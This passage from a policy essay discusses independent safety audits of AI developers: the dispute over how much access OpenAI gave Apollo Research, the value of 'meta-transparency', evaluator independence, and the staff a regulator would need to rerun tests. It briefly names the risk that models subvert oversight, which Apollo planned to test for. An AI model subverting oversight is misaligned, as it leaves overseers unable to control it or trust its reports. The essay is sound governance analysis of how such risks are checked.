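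Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed that Apollo had spoken out while the two were still negotiating. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both statements. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

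Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI had described a two-stage assessment, so Chen may mean that more access would follow. Apollo planned to examine four claims: that training hadn't rewarded models for subverting oversight, that strong tests didn't provoke subversion, that no model had attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Examining only one part of one model's training could help Apollo assess some of the first claim, but would give it almost no evidence about internal use. Nightingale's researchers also thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

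The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its evaluation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Without it, readers could have taken a final report on one part of one training run to mean that the company had no problems. A regulator should require the same right in any evaluation it means to rely on.

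### Independence, cost and staffing

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Those are good rules, but an evaluator that the company can dismiss may still fear losing access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what evaluators find before the evaluators publish it. Such a delay is normal for security holes, but for a faulty risk test it would be reasonable only if the regulator heard about the fault at once, since the developer might release a model in the meantime.

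The European Commission's own experts would be in a stronger position, because the Commission appoints them and decides what access they need. A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared staff, ownership or resources, but these ties don't automatically disqualify anyone. That leniency is probably unavoidable for now, because a strict ban would exclude most of the people who know how to do the job. METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Transluce have all worked with developers during 2026.

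Rerunning a sample of tests would take relatively few staff. If repeating five tests takes three people 20 working days, covering ten developers that each release four major models a year would take 2,400 person-days, or about 11 full-time staff. Repeating all 20 tests would take about 44 staff, and a permanent team of six at every developer would take 60. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's whole safety unit, so random reruns look feasible, but a permanent team at every developer does not. Computing costs for automated tests are modest, and for uplift trials the regulator could regrade the participants' original work instead of repeating the trial.

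Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which protects its independence but leaves donors to pay for work that benefits a very rich company. A regulator could instead charge developers a fee and choose the evaluators itself, much as the European Central Bank charges the banks it supervises. Evaluators would then have less reason to please the company they were testing.

Evaluators already inside a company could also save a regulator much work by confirming which checkpoint staff tested or watching them repeat a run. But at OpenAI, Transluce's unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Adding the regulator to the recipients would need no extra staff, and whether the developer was willing to agree would be informative.
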